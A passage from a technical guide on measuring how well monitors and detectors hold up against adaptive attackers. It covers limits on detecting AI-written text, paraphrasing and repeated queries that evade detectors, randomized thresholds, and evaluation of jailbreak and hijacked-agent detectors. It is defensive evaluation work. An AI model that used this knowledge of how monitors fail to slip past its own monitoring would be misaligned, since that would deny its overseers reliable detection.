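With TV at 0.383, the ceiling on AUC is 0.81, while the best guaranteed AUC is 0.760. Sadasivan and colleagues show that some pairs of distributions reach the ceiling, but normal distributions like these don't. The ceiling is especially loose at a low FPR. At an FPR of 1%, it allows a TPR of 39%, but the best rule has a TPR of only 9%. TV is the gap between TPR and FPR at the threshold where that gap is largest, which here has an FPR of 31%. A good monitor is therefore impossible when the ceiling is low, and may not exist even when it is high.

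### Whether the ceiling rules out detecting AI text

Sadasivan and colleagues applied the ceiling to detectors that try to separate text written by language models from text written by people. They argue that as models get better at imitating people, TV will shrink and even the best detector will become unreliable. If TV fell to 0.2, no detector could have an AUC above 0.68. Catching 90% of AI text at an FPR of 1% requires a TV of at least 0.89.

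The theorem holds for any two distributions, but the prediction depends on the assumption that TV shrinks as models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that estimating TV for real text is extremely hard. They tested the assumption on artificial sequences of three tokens and on text from four sizes of GPT-2. To make the GPT-2 calculation feasible, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared only the sequences of groups. In both experiments, TV fell as the models grew. But grouping words can only hide differences, so the GPT-2 figures estimate a lower bound on TV, which could fall while the true TV stays large.

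A detector's poor score doesn't show that the TV is small either. DetectGPT's AUC fell from 0.965 to 0.252 after Sadasivan and colleagues had another model paraphrase the AI text. Reversing its scores would give an AUC of 0.748 on the same text. By the ceiling formula, that implies a TV of at least 0.29, so the paraphrases were still distinguishable from human writing.

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) objects that a detector may see more than one sample from the same source. If the samples are independent and TV is above 0, the TV between collections of samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow, so enough text makes detection possible. In the running example with a budget of 1, suppose that each account's cases are either all harmful or all harmless, and that their scores are independent. At an FPR of 5%, a rule that averages four scores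 catches 64% of harmful accounts, and one that averages nine catches 91%. With a budget of 2, TV is 0, so seeing more cases doesn't help.

Sadasivan and colleagues reply that the sentences in a document are correlated, and that a teacher can't ask a student for many essays to check one. Both arguments have merit, and the survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) presents both sets of results. The objection they are answering is strongest for a platform that watches an account over months. Later work has developed tests for streams of data, including a procedure in *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* (2026) that adapts as observations arrive and has guarantees on when it will stop.

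A developer can also raise TV by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the model's choice of words. The ceiling for watermarked text can be close to 1. Under attack, however, the ceiling depends on the TV after someone has paraphrased the text, and a good paraphraser may remove most of the pattern.

### Mixing two thresholds

An operator can sometimes improve a guarantee by choosing between two thresholds at random for each case. Suppose that the thresholds have FPRs F₁ and F₂ and worst-case TPRs T₁ and T₂, and that the operator uses threshold 1 with probability p. The FPR is then pF₁ + (1 − p)F₂. Against any particular attack, the TPR is the same weighted average of the two thresholds' TPRs under that attack. Those are at least T₁ and T₂, so

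worst-case TPR of the mixture ≥ pT₁ + (1 − p)T₂.

As p varies, these points trace the straight line between the two worst-case points on the ROC plot. Barreno and colleagues describe the same interpolation for data without an attacker. The proof shows that it also works under attack, because it only multiplies lower bounds by positive weights and adds them, so the result is still a lower bound. Flipping the labels does not work under attack, because it subtracts the TPR from 1, which turns a lower bound into an upper bound.

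If attackers simply minimize the score, the same attack is best against both thresholds, so mixing them gives a point on the straight line between their points on the worst-case ROC curve. Mixing therefore helps only where the curve lies below such a line. With an attack budget of 1, it never does, so mixing doesn't help. For example, mixing the thresholds for FPRs of 1% and 10% to get an overall FPR of 5% gives a TPR of 22%, compared with 26% for a single threshold. With a budget of 3, the whole curve lies below the line between its endpoints, and the best mixture is between flagging everything and flagging nothing, which is the same as flagging at random.

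In an intermediate example, half of the harmful cases arrive unaltered and attackers can give the other half any score they like. At an FPR of 5%, a single threshold catches 32% of harmful cases, and no other rule does better. At an FPR of 50%, a single threshold catches only 49%, but the operator can catch 66% by using a threshold of 1.16 for 57% of cases and flagging all of the other 43%. At an FPR of 20%, mixing the two rules this way gains only about one percentage point.

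The mixed rule treats all scores below 1.16 alike because attackers have so much control over that range. Peter Huber found the same pattern in 1965, in the paper that Fauß and colleagues credit with founding the field. He showed that when a fixed fraction of observations could take any value, the rule with the best worst-case performance clips the likelihood ratio, so that extreme values carry no extra weight.

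### Randomized thresholds in intrusion detection

Attackers often care how much they gain from an attack, as well as whether they evade the monitor. *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, by Lisý, Kessl and Pevný, studies this for network intrusion detectors. Its main example is an attacker who guesses passwords on a server. Guessing faster brings a larger reward but is easier to detect, and detection gets the attacker's address blocked.

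With a fixed threshold, the attacker stays just within it. Suppose the limit is 10 guesses per second, and the attacker gains 1 point for each undetected guess per second but loses 2 points if detected. The attacker then makes 10 guesses per second. If the operator instead sets the limit to 4 with probability q and 10 otherwise, making 10 guesses earns 10(1 − q) − 2q points on average, while making 4 is never detected and earns 4. Once q exceeds one half, the attacker does better by slowing down to 4.

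Lisý and colleagues calculated the best mixtures for ROC curves from a real intrusion detection system. They assumed that half of the attackers respond to the rule and half attack regardless. The operator's loss combined false alarms with missed attacks, with each missed attack weighted by its strength. They compared each mixture with the best single threshold against the same attackers, for their main examples and 34 other curves.

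| What the attacker knows | Cost reduction, range | Average |
|---|---|---|
| The probabilities of each threshold, but not the draw | 5–20% | 15% |
| Neither, since both sides choose at once | 0.5–14% | 9% |

The operator did better by announcing the probabilities, because the announcement pushed attackers toward weaker attacks. In one of the main examples, the operator used the threshold that was best against unresponsive attackers 54% of the time, and attackers still cut the strength of their attacks by more than half. But the operator also spent 13.5% of the time at a threshold with an FPR of almost 80%, which few security teams could handle. The savings come from calculations with assumed costs and rewards, so operators should redo them with their own figures.

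Lisý and colleagues also warn against interpolating ROC curves when attackers choose their strength. Their warning is consistent with the straight-line guarantee, which covers the TPR but not the damage. The earlier fraudster's disguised payments of $10,000 and $4,000 score 1.5 and 0.5. At a fixed threshold of 1, only the smaller payment gets through, so the fraudster sends that one and the bank loses $4,000. If the bank switches at random between thresholds of 0.4 and 1.6, either payment gets through half the time, so the fraudster sends the larger one. The monitor then catches half of the fraudster's payments instead of none, but the average loss rises to $5,000.

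### If the attacker sees the draw or can retry

The straight-line guarantee still holds if attackers see which threshold the operator has drawn but must send their cases anyway, because T₁ and T₂ are already worst cases against someone who knows the threshold. If attackers can also wait, they will send everything when the higher threshold is in force, and the guarantee drops to that threshold's TPR.

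Any benefit beyond the straight line depends on keeping the draw secret from the attacker. Suppose one version of a harmful case evades only monitor A and another evades only monitor B. Either monitor alone has a worst-case TPR of 0, but an operator who picks one of them at random catches the case half the time, whichever version the attacker sends. An attacker who sees the pick can send the version that evades that monitor. The savings that Lisý and colleagues found would also disappear if the password guesser could see the draw, because the guesser would stay just below whatever limit was in force.

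Retries are a problem even if every draw stays secret. In the mixture of thresholds for FPRs of 1% and 10%, a case that scores between the two is flagged 44% of the time. If the operator makes a new draw for each attempt, an attacker who submits the case five times has a 98% chance of getting it through at least once. Sadasivan and colleagues likewise found that an attacker could fool most of the detectors they tested with five queries to each.

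The operator can remove this advantage by drawing one threshold at random for each account and keeping it. Repeated attempts from an account then face the same threshold, and the straight-line guarantee applies to accounts as long as attackers cannot open new ones or choose among several. But some honest customers will face the stricter threshold every time and get far more false alarms than others who behave the same way.

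## Choosing a threshold and reporting the result

Most operators will use a single threshold, usually chosen according to how many flags their reviewers can check. At that threshold, the curve under attack gives the share of harmful cases they can expect to catch. To work out how many flags will be correct, they also need the base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful.

### From review capacity to a threshold

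Suppose that the monitor in the running example scores 100,000 cases a day, that 100 of them are harmful, and that attackers can lower harmful scores by 1. The operator can work through four steps:

1. Divide the number of false alarms that reviewers can check in a day by the number of harmless cases. This gives the highest affordable FPR.
2. Find the threshold that produces this FPR on harmless cases.
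3. Read off the TPR under attack at that threshold.
4. Calculate the precision, which is the share of flagged cases that are harmful.

If π is the base rate, here 0.001, then

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

| FPR | False alarms a day | TPR, no attack | TPR, attacked | Precision, no attack | Precision, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 64% | 26% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
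| 1% | 999 | 37% | 9% | 3.6% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 14% | 2% | 12% | 1.8% |

At an FPR of 5%, one flag in 79 marks a harmful case without an attack, and one in 193 does under attack. A team that can check only about 1,000 flags a day has to raise the threshold until the FPR is 1%. The monitor then catches 37 of the day's 100 harmful cases without an attack and 9 under attack.

Reviewers are unlikely to notice the attack from their workload. At an FPR of 5%, the attack reduces flags from about 5,059 a day to 5,021, while the daily total typically varies by about 70 by chance.

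The operator also has to count how many decisions the monitor makes. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026), which tests detectors for industrial plants, derives its false-alarm limit from this count. A detector that decides every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day, so an FPR of 0.1% means about three false alarms a day and 1% means about 29. One of the paper's detectors produces about one score for every 20 from the others, so it raises far fewer false alarms at the same FPR.

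An operator can increase review capacity by hiring more people. Under attack, raising the FPR from 1% to 5% catches about 17 more harmful cases a day and adds about 4,000 reviews, or about 240 per extra case caught. Whether the extra reviews are worth it depends on the cost of a missed case. Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006), in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, choose the point on the ROC curve with the lowest expected cost. As false alarms become more expensive or intrusions rarer, that point moves toward (0, 0), where the detector flags nothing. An operator whose lowest-cost point is (0, 0) needs more staff or a better detector.

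### Precision when harm is rare

Low precision also affects how reviewers behave. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusive record would need an FPR of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, precision would be about 2%. Axelsson expected a security officer to learn to ignore such alarms, even with enough time to investigate them all. If that happens, the share of harmful cases that reviewers stop will be lower than the TPR.

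For a given base rate and FPR, precision rises with the TPR, so a valid lower bound on the TPR also gives a lower bound on precision. But attackers can also influence the base rate and the FPR. Cárdenas and colleagues model an intruder who can evade detection, trigger false alarms and choose how often to attack. Precision is lowest when the intruder evades detection and triggers false alarms as much as possible, and attacks rarely.

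An operator therefore shouldn't judge a monitor by its precision alone. If attackers in the running example send twice as many harmful cases, precision under attack at an FPR of 5% rises from 0.5% to 1.0%, even though the monitor has not improved and twice as many harmful cases get through.

### Plotting precision instead of FPR

Very low FPRs are hard to interpret. Cárdenas and Baras (2006), in *Evaluation of Classifiers*, ask whether an FPR of 0.001 is much better than one of 0.005. In the running example without an attack, one flag in 8 is real at the first FPR and one in 19 at the second, and these shares are easier to compare. Cárdenas and Baras therefore proposed the B-ROC (Bayesian ROC) curve, which keeps TPR on the vertical axis but replaces FPR on the horizontal axis with 1 − precision, the share of flags that are false.

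The B-ROC curve depends on the base rate, so Cárdenas and Baras draw one curve for each plausible value. Without an attack, at an FPR of 5%, 98.7% of the example monitor's flags are false if 1 case in 1,000 is harmful, and 41% are false if 1 in 10 is. Under attack, these shares rise to 99.5% and 63%. An operator who is unsure of the base rate can see from these curves how much it matters.

Random flagging gives a vertical line on this plot because its precision always equals the base rate. A monitor below the diagonal of the ROC plot lies to the right of that line. With an attack budget of 3 and an FPR of 5%, only about one in 12,000 flagged cases is harmful, compared with one in 1,000 of all cases.

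### How a high AUC can mislead

Because the AUC averages the TPR over all FPRs, a monitor that catches nothing until the FPR reaches 5% and everything after that still has an AUC of 0.95. Two studies from late 2026 show how much this matters in practice, even without adaptive attackers.

Abbasi and colleagues tested detectors of hijacked AI agents. One had an AUC of 0.879. They set its threshold to catch 80% of the hijacked runs in the training data, and on the test data it had a TPR of 77% and an FPR of 19%. If 2% of runs were hijacked, its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every hijacked run it caught. On the study's own test set, where about half the runs were hijacked, the same TPR and FPR give a precision of about 80%. In the earlier evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues reviewed, hijacked or anomalous runs made up 16% to 86% of the test cases, and no evaluation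 varied that share.

Precision also depended on the mix of harmless runs. The detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs but 39% of harder ones. At a 2% base rate, precision would be 0.117 if all harmless runs were ordinary and 0.039 if all were hard. A precision figure should therefore come with a description of the harmless runs as well as the base rate.

*Beyond AUROC* tested jailbreak detectors at thresholds set for an FPR of 5% on real users' prompts. Against one family of attacks, the main detector had an AUC of 0.942 with the language model Llama 2, but a TPR of only 11%. With Llama 3, its AUC was 0.918 and its TPR was 0.2%. If the scores had followed two normal distributions with equal spread, as in the running example, an AUC of 0.942 would have given a TPR of about 72%.

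The attack scores on Llama 2 were bunched just below the threshold. A slightly lower threshold raised the FPR from 5.4% to 7.6% and the TPR from 11% to 100%. An operator who could tolerate the extra false alarms would gain a lot from that change, but the AUC doesn't show this.

Choosing a detector by its AUC can also lead to the wrong choice. On Llama 3, the main detector had a mean AUC of 0.962 over twelve families of attacks, while a simpler one had 0.938. With thresholds set for an FPR of 1%, the main detector caught 17% of attacks on average, while the simpler one caught 42%. At an FPR of 5%, the main detector was slightly ahead, with 74% against 68%.

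### How many harmless cases a low FPR requires

A test with no false alarms does not show that the FPR is zero. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of a simple rule for complications they had never seen. If an event has not happened in n independent cases, and n is more than 30, the upper 95% confidence limit on its probability is about 3/n. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the exact limit:

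1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a monitor raises no false alarms on 300 harmless cases, the tester can claim only that its FPR is below about 1%. Claiming an FPR below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless cases without a false alarm. The same rule applies to missed attacks. A monitor that flags all 50 attacked cases in a test could still miss up to 6% of cases attacked in the same way.

This uncertainty greatly affects precision when harm is rare. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) describes a newborn who tested positive for a disorder that affects perhaps 1 baby in 250,000. The test had produced no positives in 13,000 earlier babies, so its FPR could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 3 in 13,000. The chance that the baby had the disorder would be 100% at the lowest of these rates and 1.7% at the highest. Smith and colleagues combined the test results with prior estimates of the FPR and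 put the chance at 5.3%. Follow-up tests showed that the baby did not have the disorder.

Choosing the threshold from a sample of harmless cases introduces another error. Suppose testers have 10,000 harmless cases and want an FPR of 0.1%, so they set the threshold at the tenth-highest score. *FARE* (2026), a paper on auditing image generators, calculates that the true FPR will lie between 0.048% and 0.171% in 95% of such samples. A cautious operator can use the fifth-highest score instead, which keeps the true FPR at or below 0.1% with about 97% confidence. In the running example, this typically lowers the TPR from 14% to about 10% without an attack, and from 1.8% to 1.1% under attack.

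With few harmless cases, the achievable FPRs are also far apart. In a sample of 200 harmless cases, each false alarm adds half a percentage point to the FPR. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* therefore reports the TPR at the highest achievable FPR within the limit and does not interpolate between points.

More cases do not help if they come from the wrong population. *Beyond AUROC* also set thresholds for an FPR of 5% using 200 prompts from a curated collection. On real users' prompts, the main detector's FPR was between 12% and 27%, depending on the language model. With 200 prompts, chance could plausibly have raised the FPR to about 9%, so most of the excess came from the difference between the two kinds of prompt. Operators should set the threshold on their own recent traffic and check the FPR on a separate sample of that traffic.

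### Resampling cases, not attack variants

The TPR needs a confidence interval too, and testers often use the bootstrap to get one. They draw a sample of the same size from the test cases, with replacement, and recalculate the TPR. They repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

Testers have to draw independent cases, not altered versions of the same case. Suppose they make 50 versions of each of 200 harmful cases, and the monitor flags every version of 52 cases and no version of the rest. The TPR is 26%, and resampling the 200 cases gives an interval of about 20% to 32%. Treating the 10,000 versions as independent would narrow the interval to about 25% to 27%, even though the extra versions add no new harmful cases.

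*AURA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, has 1,249 test items derived from 152 original records of agent behavior. It uses a cluster bootstrap, which resamples the original records and keeps all the items that came from each one. In *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026), a cluster bootstrap made the intervals for one comparison about 1.5 times as wide as when the calculation ignored the groups.

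The harmful cases may share a template, an author or a campaign. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives a standard correction for this. If the average group has m cases and the correlation within groups is ρ, testers divide the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If the 200 cases came from 20 templates of ten cases each, with a correlation of 0.3, they would carry about as much information as 54 independent cases. The interval around 26% would widen to about 14% to 38%.

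The bootstrap fails when the sample contains no errors, because every resample will contain none either. Testers can then use the exact limit above. For grouped data, they can instead add one invented individual with one success and one failure before resampling, as *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) proposes.

Attack searches involve chance too, so a second search might find different evasions. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) resamples attack runs as well as test items, which works because it reports averages over runs. Resampling runs works less well when testers keep the lowest score from all runs, because a resample of ten runs contains only six or seven different ones on average, so it tends to give a weaker attack. Those testers can instead show how the TPR falls as they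 add runs.

Such an interval doesn't cover attacks that nobody tried. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) states that its interval reflects only the choice of test cases, not other factors such as the choice of attack templates. The interval of 20% to 32% likewise covers only the testers' own attacks.

### What to report

Besides the threat model, Cárdenas and Baras ask evaluators to state the assumptions behind the test, since attackers will first try to violate them. For a ROC curve under attack, a report should include:

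1. The attack set, and how the testers checked that altered cases still did harm.
2. What the attackers knew about the monitor, what feedback they got and how often they could retry.
3. The effort they spent, in people, time and queries, and whether the TPR was still falling when they stopped.
4. The results of the checks on attack strength, including any that failed.
5. The unattacked and attacked curves on the same plot. A logarithmic FPR axis makes the low FPRs readable.
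6. The TPR with and without an attack at an FPR fixed before the test, with intervals and the number of independent cases. If there are several families of attacks, each needs its own TPR.
7. The precision at several plausible base rates, with a description of the harmless cases.
8. What would void the lower bound, such as an update to the monitor or an attack from outside the attack set.

The following sentence reports a test of the example monitor badly:

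> Adaptive testing shows that the monitor has an AUC of 0.760 and will catch at least 26% of attacks.

It gives no FPR, and it assumes that nobody will ever attack the monitor better than the testers did. A sound version takes more words:

> The monitor's threshold was set where it flagged 5% of 5,000 harmless cases (95% interval 4.4% to 5.6%). At that threshold, it caught 64% of 200 independent harmful cases without an attack. Two testers with access to the monitor's weights then spent three weeks disguising the harmful cases within the stated attack set, after which it caught 26% (interval 20% to 32%). If 1 case in 1,000 is harmful, about 1 in 190 flagged cases would be harmful under this attack. The 26% is an estimated lower bound on the catch rate only for attackers who stay within that set and do no better than these testers, and it no longer applies after any change to the monitor.
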